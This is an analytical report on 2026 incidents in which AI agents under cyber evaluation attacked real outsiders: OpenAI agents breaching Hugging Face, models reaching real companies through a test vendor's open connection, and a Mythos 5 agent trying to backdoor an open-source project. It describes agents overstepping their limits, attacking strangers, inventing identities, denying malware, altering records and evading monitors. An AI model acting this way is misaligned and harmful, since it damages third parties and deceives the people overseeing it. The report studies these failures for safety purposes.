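Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and in its first disclosure it credited this system with flagging the compromise. In two later accounts, tools detected signs of the attack but staff were not adequately warned. According to noze, several tools produced signals, but nothing raised the severity of the alerts, so staff did not see the full extent of the attack while it was under way. Tech Trenches reported in *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* that the system connected the signals but did not alert the on-call team. SANS, a security training organisation, added that the early probes had each been too weak to trigger an escalation.

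The weekend timing made this worse. The agents moved from one worker to several clusters on Saturday and early on Sunday, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. They spent roughly two and a half days inside, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A prompt call to a responder on Saturday evening might have come before the agents read the connector's credential. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

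Hugging Face ended the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It closed both flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters may start. It also hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. As far as the company knew at that point, the attacker could well have been a criminal. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that the security company Sysdig had reported the first fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier the same month.

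### Reconstructing the attack

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. It matched these logs with its own records to work out which commands the agents had run and what those commands had returned. Reading more than 17,000 events by hand would have taken too long, so the company asked language models to build a timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to SANS, the logs were full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like malicious software.

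Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models hosted on the providers' own servers. It had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that they treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so neither the stolen credentials nor the attacker's data left the company during the analysis. The company said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

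Much of the work was decoding the agents' messages, which they had compressed, scrambled and split into pieces. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding. If it had stopped at the simple search, it could have left those secrets in use.

The refusals soon became part of a wider argument about open models. Nvidia cited the incident when it launched an alliance to promote open models, and argued that defenders need AI they can run and adapt themselves. Help Net Security wrote that an effective defence would have been impossible with the guarded commercial models, which goes beyond what Hugging Face reported. Hugging Face said the safeguards had blocked its analysis of the logs, but did not say they had delayed the containment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the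 alliance's supporters that open access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson, that defenders should have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Providers could exempt verified responders from those safeguards, but SANS does not regard an exemption process as a substitute for a model that the team has already tested. That seems right during an attack, because someone outside the company would have to approve the exemption in time. Using the exempted model would also mean sending stolen credentials to an outside provider.

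### Modal's customer and Organization 1

The agents' outside base was a CyberGym application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The application evaluated code that users sent it and required no login. On 9 July, an agent gained root access inside the customer's container, and agents directed the attack on Hugging Face from there. They used exposed credentials to query outside services and forwarded traffic through temporary connections. They also connected this machine to Hugging Face's private network.

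OpenAI reported that the agents did not compromise Modal's platform, and Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." The isolation therefore protected Modal's other customers, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents only needed the container to send traffic to the internet, which it could do. The customer made a serious mistake by leaving an application that runs strangers' code open to everyone, but it had no reason to expect agents from an AI developer's test.

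The other service, which OpenAI has not named and calls Organization 1, stores software files, including container images. By 9 July, the agents had an already public credential for one user's account there. Until 13 July, they kept stolen credentials, responses from Hugging Face's systems and malicious files in the account. They also used it to supply the false container image and the Ruby package for their attack on OpenAI's own registry. One agent also altered the account by adding a label to a container image in an existing repository. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1's systems or data beyond this account.

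In late July, OpenAI counted four accounts at four services that agents had entered with exposed credentials during the incident, according to The Hacker News. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. The storage account matches Organization 1. The relay resembles the Modal application, but that application needed no login, according to OpenAI's August report. Either the July wording was imprecise or the agents had another relay.

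The list of those affected has since grown. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions further incidents that outside researchers have linked to OpenAI's agents, involving RubyGems (the public store for Ruby software) and a dormant German wiki.

### How far Hugging Face shares the responsibility

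Hugging Face's weaknesses were ordinary, and the company acknowledged that a capable human attacker could have found them. The agents differed in their speed. Hugging Face concluded in its timeline, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." An attacker that tests thousands of paths over a weekend will eventually try the one with the faulty permission.

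This is a good reason for Hugging Face to fix its permissions, but it does not make the company a party to the test. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* notes that OpenAI had authorised a sandbox test, not an intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target and did not know the test was running, so it could not prepare for it. If a tester could excuse an escape by pointing to the victim's weaknesses, the consequences of testing would fall on whichever organisations the agents happened to reach, many of which will be less well defended than Hugging Face.

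OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Its agents had taken over the package registry in June, and OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July with the registry still in place. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and other researchers thought the agents were trying to find a way in, but saw no evidence that they had succeeded. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a file, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described.

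Wiedermann-Moeller considered May a missed chance to prevent the July attack. Hugging Face might also have noticed the strange files it received, but a site that accepts files from anyone can easily mistake a few malformed uploads for users' errors. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, so it could have read what they were trying to do. It has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

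OpenAI is therefore mostly responsible for the intrusion, which it could have prevented by keeping its agents contained. Hugging Face is responsible for part of the intrusion's extent, because the connector's excessive rights gave the agents access to more systems and the missing weekend alert gave them more time. It owes its customers better protection whoever the attacker is, since a criminal could have used the same flaws and would have had no reason to stop at benchmark answers. The users who left credentials in public and Modal's customer contributed less.

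Criminal law may not follow this division. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after its author lost control of it. The comparison is weak on intent, because Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, while OpenAI described its agents' actions as unintended. The Act's main offences generally require intentional access without permission, which is different from carelessness about a test environment, even after several warnings.

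## One test vendor's misconfiguration and the laboratories that relied on it

OpenAI's agents had to find software flaws to leave their tests, but Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers, left an ordinary internet connection open during its tests. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used that connection to break into real websites and company systems.

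Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded Irregular in 2023. It has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Before a model's release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulated attacks with that model and at least one other for comparison. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the usual turnaround at 48 to 72 hours.

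### An open connection and a false description

Anthropic told its models in every prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines had it. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed until late July. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Lahav blamed human error and time pressure and said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended. He has disclosed few technical details, so it is unclear which setting was wrong and whose job it was to check it. He also said Irregular solved the problem on the day it happened, but he can only mean the day someone found it, because Anthropic's models had already used open connections in January and April.

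A trust boundary needs something that checks what crosses it, such as a firewall that drops forbidden traffic whatever the sender believes or wants. A sentence in a prompt does not block traffic, because the network carries a model's requests regardless of what the prompt says.

Anthropic's sentence described the environment without forbidding anything, and the prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. A model that found a working connection therefore broke no rule by using it. The false description also made the real internet harder to recognise.

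In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as telling the model not to access the internet. Such instructions are clearer, but nothing enforces them.

### The shared name, the package and the scan

Irregular designed one evaluation to test whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a medium-sized company's database. Its engineers gave the fictional company a name that matched a real domain. They also gave the model the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In four runs, however, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and found the real company online. It exploited weaknesses in that company's systems, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production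 data. Anthropic did not mention in July that the model had also deleted records. It added this in September.

Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company it had not looked for. In its scenario, the model found a fictional company's instructions for new developers, which included installing a package from the public repository PyPI. The package did not exist, and the model wrote a malicious one and published it under that name, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it.

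The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it first thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package.

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

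Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, pointed out that this differed from ordinary lateral movement because the 15 systems fetched the package themselves in the normal course of their work, and the model never initiated a connection to them. Controlling which outsiders could connect to its systems would not have protected a company, and the tester could not have listed in advance who was at risk.

The third incident involved an internal research model. Unable to reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application. It used well-known techniques, such as reading credentials from a debug page the company had left exposed.

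### When the targets looked real

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, but it continued the attack. It treated the company as in scope because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network, and it almost never tested this assumption.

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay", but then dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for a website's identity) and mistook them for fakes. It also treated the calendar year, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When automated scanners began to install its package, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

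The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Later it noticed that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It decided that the target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, and said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better. It also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different scenario and saw different signs that its target was real. Opus 4.7 had four runs, and the others had one each. A fair comparison would put every model in the same situation many times.

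Anthropic later did something close to that. It restarted the models from points within the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. The research model continued its attack in most of these repeats, so it may have stopped in the real run by luck. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little when Anthropic made the environment look more real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

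Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are a much better basis for comparing models than the original incidents, but they may not carry over to the real internet. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

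### One run in 23,500

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own past cyber evaluations for signs of internet access. It began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified the three incidents, and on Monday it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach at first had noticed nothing.

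The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. People could not have read that much material quickly, so an AI agent did the searching. It found six affected runs, or one in 23,501.

At that rate, spot checks are nearly useless. A reviewer who reads *n* transcripts at random out of *N* has roughly a (1 − *n*/*N*)⁶ chance of missing all six affected runs, which is about 96% for 1,000 transcripts. The reviewer would have to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance of finding at least one affected run, and about 55,400 for a 95% chance. Finding a particular incident is harder still. Only one run published the malicious package, so a reviewer who read a random tenth of the transcripts would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

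The calculation also assumes that the reviewer will recognise an affected run when reading it. Each of these runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular found that models usually left the simulation late, often after hundreds of turns. Until the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended.

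The figure of 1 in 23,500 does not measure how likely a model with an open connection is to attack a stranger. The total number of runs behind it appears to include many outside Irregular's environments, so the rate inside them was probably higher. Irregular put its own rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

A much quicker check would have been to try to reach an outside address from the container before the first run. The attempt would have succeeded and exposed the mistake. Attacks on outsiders were rare, but the open connection was there in every run of a misconfigured environment, even when the model never used it. The check takes seconds, though someone would have to repeat it for each experiment because Irregular changes the parameters between them.

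Irregular defended its failure to notice by arguing that logs of hacking tests are hard to monitor. They are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security company TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before selling its services (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

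Irregular's argument applies to judging whether an attack is legitimate, which a monitor did not need to do here. In an environment that is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model uses it for.

### The incident that the first search missed

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into third parties' systems. A working way to end the run might have prevented the break-ins. According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, the incident went undetected until August. Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no more severe than the other three.

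The July search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them while collecting material for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The search had covered only runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, and a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents themselves.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has found the serious cases, although Anthropic used its own model to review its own transcripts.

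### What the other developers disclosed

| Developer | What its models got into | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations' systems, from April | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Third parties' systems, in January | August, from its own transcripts | 9 September |
| OpenAI | A real website | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
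| Meta | One outside organisation | Late July, according to Irregular | By 7 August |
| Google | Three companies' systems, in May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) described an incident that closely resembles Anthropic's first. The test should have been offline, and the model had been told that it was, but the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials for the site and used them. Irregular told OpenAI that it had found no effect beyond the site's data.

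Meta has published very little. It said in a statement that its models had breached another organisation in a similar way to the earlier cases, and it promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. The statement is quoted in The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, the original of the Indian Express article.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, the last of the four developers to speak, confirmed that its Gemini model had inadvertently broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were the same issue and that in late July it had told the developers concerned.

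If so, Irregular already knew about Google's case in early August, when it declined to tell Martin (2026) whether any other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. Later in the same post, it referred to "some of the relevant parties". A vendor has good reason not to name a client before the client is ready, but Irregular could have said there were other cases without naming anyone.

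Constantin sees a single misconfigured test environment as a supplier-management problem, not the evidence about what models can do that four laboratories each losing control of a model would provide. She is right that the four developers' disclosures should not count as four independent failures of containment. But sharing a vendor put each developer at a disadvantage, because each could examine only its own transcripts. Only Irregular could have seen that the same mistake affected several clients, and it did not know about the mistake. OpenAI heard of its case two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. Without Anthropic's review, the others might have waited much longer.

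### One scenario or three

Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that its customers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

Treating the name collision and the open connection as two separate mistakes explains part of the difference. The collision occurred in one scenario, which Irregular ran with several customers' models. Irregular confirmed that this incident involved "a few" of its customers, and OpenAI's description matches the incident. The open connection affected more than one scenario, and Irregular attributed most of the issues it had found to internet access controls.

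One scenario's unlucky company name does not explain the rest of the disagreement, because neither the package on PyPI nor the scan of 9,000 targets depended on that name. Irregular's sentence is accurate only if "scenario" means a whole set of evaluations with the same network settings. If "scenario" means one exercise, Anthropic's more detailed account contradicts that sentence.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. The difference is considerable for the organisations that the models broke into, because each had to replace its own credentials and check its own data.

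Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the name collision: human oversight, a real domain that was not widely known, and the fact that new domains can appear after a test is finished. Irregular promised to check its fictional names again before each run. That would help if the domain was new, but if the domain already existed and the first check missed it, a second check of the same kind might miss it too. Using a name under a reserved ending such as ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet, would remove the risk for web addresses but make the test somewhat less realistic.

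### Operational failure or model failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.

There is good evidence that the test environments caused the incidents. The models had no barrier to break through, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. The models used basic techniques and pursued only the task they had been given, without trying to hide their actions. Their capture-the-flag tasks also required them to break into something, and Anthropic had told them that everything around them was simulated. Irregular reached the same conclusion as Anthropic and added that the real domain had been so poorly protected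 that most frontier models could have exploited it. Models from four developers all attacked outsiders in Irregular's environments, which also suggests that the environments were a cause, though the models could share a weakness as well.

The July judgement relied heavily on what the models had written about their situation. Anthropic has since said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In its September assessment, it described the models as reckless and their reasoning as biased towards any reading of the evidence that let them continue.

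The case against Mythos 5 is the most detailed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. So the evidence was recognisable, and the model had discounted it. The model also noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. It was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Analysis of the model's internal activity also supported the case against it, but Anthropic called that evidence weak.

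Opus 4.7 is a simpler case. It recognized that the company was real, so a false belief that the target was simulated cannot explain its attack. It also never established that it had permission.

Anthropic's July judgement is therefore right about how the models reached outsiders, but not about what they did next. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, so isolation is the first thing to repair. However, other environments will fail in ways nobody has foreseen, and the harm will then depend on the model. The gap between 80% and 30% in the same simulated exercise suggests developers can reduce that harm considerably, though not to zero. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of both operational security and alignment.

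### What contracts should settle

Before July, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration, and neither company had checked it well enough to find the open connection. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, the sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model itself. The tester checks this before every evaluation and has the model being tested try to break out under close supervision.

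This leaves most of the checking to the tester, who has a deadline to meet. If Lahav is right that time pressure contributed to the mistake, a contract that sets a turnaround of two or three days affects safety. A developer would be better protected with a right to run its own connection test from inside the container and a rule that no evaluation starts until both parties have the result.

Contracts also need to cover impossible tasks. Anthropic wants testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents that cannot reach a target look for other ways to succeed. That happened in its first and third incidents, and OpenAI's agents behaved similarly on unsolvable ExploitGym tasks. But according to The Indian Express, Irregular sometimes sets impossible tasks on purpose and scores the techniques a model tries. Such a test may be useful, but the developer should have to approve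 it and know that the isolation is stronger than usual.

Someone also has to read the logs while the test is running, because logs that no one reads are of little use to a victim. Lowenstein Sandler observed that the parties whose models did the damage had the evidence all along but looked at it only after an unrelated event. Anthropic now expects testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes outside its scope.

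Monitoring network traffic is especially important. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them. An alarm triggered by any connection to a public address would not have been affected by those claims.

Records of how each test was set up matter most when someone discovers a mistake months later. A commentary in SC Media recommended that vendors keep a dated record of every run, listing the environment version, the network access actually in force, the targets, the model's safeguards and whether the run shared services with other customers. With reliable records like these, Anthropic could have looked up which runs had an open connection. Instead it searched 141,006 transcripts, missed some, and went on to search 481 million.

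Customers also need to hear about mistakes found in someone else's test. The commentary noted that most notification clauses cover only incidents in the customer's own engagement, such as a leak of its data. It proposed a duty to notify every customer whose runs used the faulty configuration or service, and a right for customers to have their past runs checked for the same fault. The vendor could do both without identifying its other customers. Irregular told OpenAI promptly, but a smaller customer may not be able to count on that without a clause. OpenAI has announced a review of its own terms for outside testing, covering isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident notification.

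The organisations that the models broke into had no contract with Irregular or the developers. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of an incident that begins in a vendor's environment and reaches theirs. This helps only companies that have such agreements. For everyone else, the developer and the vendor would have to agree in advance which of them will inform outsiders, and how quickly. Anthropic notified the companies its models had affected three days after it identified the incidents, but months after the earliest intrusion.

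## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with open internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they could get online without a registry flaw or a connection that a vendor had left open by mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of them used this access to offer malicious code to strangers and deceive the people who questioned it.

### The set-up

The agents worked on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for testing how far a model can get in a break-in. AISI wanted to compare a range it already used with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts, including 43 by Claude Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI, no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. They didn't need to, because the tests gave them open internet access.

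According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, but the prompt seems to have set some limits. OpenAI said that both of its model's unsanctioned actions used routes to the internet that the main prompt forbade, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. When AISI later questioned Mythos 5 about the exercise, the model referred to a list of things that were out of scope. The prompt most likely ruled out certain targets and connections but had no general rule against involving outsiders.

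AISI published the prompt. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded from it that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. That is a fair description of Mythos 5's behaviour but is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its own model.

### What the agents did

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautioned that these are counts, not rates, because AISI had not established that the two models faced the same conditions. It is somewhat better to compare the share of runs with unsanctioned actions, which was nine of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 and one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these runs were not independent, because one agent left messages on GitHub offering to work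 with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, the site where programmers publish and review code, for a word related to the range's theme and found a developer's project with a matching name. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's network records. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent decided to get malicious code into software that one of them maintained, expecting a machine inside the range to install the next update.

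The agent hid the code in a working bug fix and submitted it under an invented identity. It also wrote to both developers under false names and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and altered the record of its earlier work. It then vouched for the code under a second invented identity, and used the first to thank the second for checking the code independently.

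The maintainer refused the change. Had they accepted it, the malware would have reached anyone working on the project and, through later releases, anyone who downloaded the software. One suspicious outsider ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, so the run had some effect on a stranger's system. AISI found no harm but acknowledged that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

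In GPT-5.6 Sol's run, by contrast, the target was a machine in the range, so the outsiders affected were the companies whose services the model used. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model opened accounts with six internet services, got past four tests meant to keep out automated users, and made its attack tools reachable from the internet. AISI's public summary describes all ten runs as targeting real people and organisations. The technical report, as Willison quoted it, more carefully describes 19 actions on the live internet, "including cases that targeted real people and organisations".

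### Causes in the environment, the instructions and the model

The technical report gives five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, which describes three of them: the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit prohibitions. AISI's public summary groups the causes under four headings and adds others. The table sorts the causes from both accounts rather than reproducing either list.

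| Cause | Concerns | AISI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Environment | Agents needed to download tools, and AISI did not expect them to approach people |
| Disabled cyber classifiers | Environment | AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do |
| No live monitoring of the evaluation | Environment | General security monitoring noticed the traffic only after the fact |
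| A misconfigured prompt in some runs | Instructions | Agents could wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the task's limits |
| No rule against involving outsiders | Instructions | Such a rule had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training |
| Persistence | Model | The agent kept looking for a way through, and some of the routes it found involved deception |

Without open internet access, the agents could still have made the same plans, but they could not have reached anyone.

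The instructions mattered too, though AISI's misconfigured prompt explains only some of the runs. A commenter on Schneier's post who summarised the technical report wrote that AISI had sometimes given agents on the harder range the instructions for the other range, and quoted a line of the prompt that told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. But some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

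AISI later tested how much the missing rule and the model itself had contributed to the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run just before the agent submitted its malicious change. Another model simulated the responses to the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications to the agent's notes, including that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

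Järviniemi and colleagues found the three attacks concerning, but the other 22 attempts are just as informative about what went wrong in July. A plain prohibition prevented most of the attacks that 16 facts about the victim had not prevented, so the lack of a prohibition was probably an important cause. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the prohibition appeared just before the attack, and a rule given at the start of a 34-hour run may have less influence by the end.

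The notes had been misleading. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in long runs the evaluation software condenses earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. In this run the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet, so it could present an early mistake to the model as fact. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones before their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the summaries cannot be the whole explanation.

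It is uncertain how the model understood its situation during the original run. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker AIs*, it first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm. It then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, and eventually wrote that the consequences were "genuine" while continuing the attack. In the later experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person.

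When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as bait, although many programmers use them. In some answers it argued that no responsible exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. It was presuming that the testers had taken care to protect strangers, but AISI had relied on the models' training to keep them away from strangers.

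Every invalid reason the researchers identified favoured continuing. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. This explanation remains a hypothesis because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Differences between models are easier to establish because the models faced the same 100 simulated scenarios, so the environment cannot account for the gap in their results. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which may have made them behave better.

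### The response, from the alert to publication

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Its earliest unsanctioned actions dated from three days earlier, 25 July. The monitoring had detected a side effect of the agent's activity, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

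Within minutes, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's actions and soon found the malicious code change on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Later that day, it disabled all users' access to the tested models and briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

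Over the following days, AISI examined all 122 runs with automated scans and manual review. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had interacted with. It also contacted others who were affected. It published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, a week after the alert. By then it had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts.

AISI responded quickly once alerted, but the alert could have come sooner. At one point, the automated system that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning appears to have refused to summarise some text because it was about deceiving reviewers and compromising accounts, according to a refusal quoted by Obsolete. A model monitoring the transcript would probably have flagged the same passage, and AISI could have acted on the warning. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept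 targeting real people despite warnings*, Anthropic has since said that its own internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

The timing of the test is also hard to defend. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and AISI began its runs four days later with open internet access and no live monitoring. AISI conceded that it had accepted the risks of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

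### Whether tests need the live internet

An attacker with internet access can look up documentation, download tools and search for information about a victim. A model that fails a test without this access may still succeed for a criminal who has it, and AISI would then have understated the model's danger to the government. This is the main reason for giving agents live access, and before July many evaluators did so. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, though he thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

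Simulating the internet avoids the danger to outsiders, but models can notice the simulation. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of attempts that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so it is unclear how the model would behave on a real network. Such results will become harder to interpret as models get better at noticing simulations. A live connection does not fully solve this problem. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated even though it was on the real internet.

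The argument against live access is that it puts people outside the test at risk. A company that hires security testers agrees to the attack and can set its limits. The two developers had not agreed to anything, and AISI could not have asked them beforehand because nobody knew whom the agent would choose. They may also have had less protection than a company like Hugging Face, which has a security team. "No evidence of harm" leaves out the time that the developers and the person who raised the alarm spent dealing with an elaborate deception.

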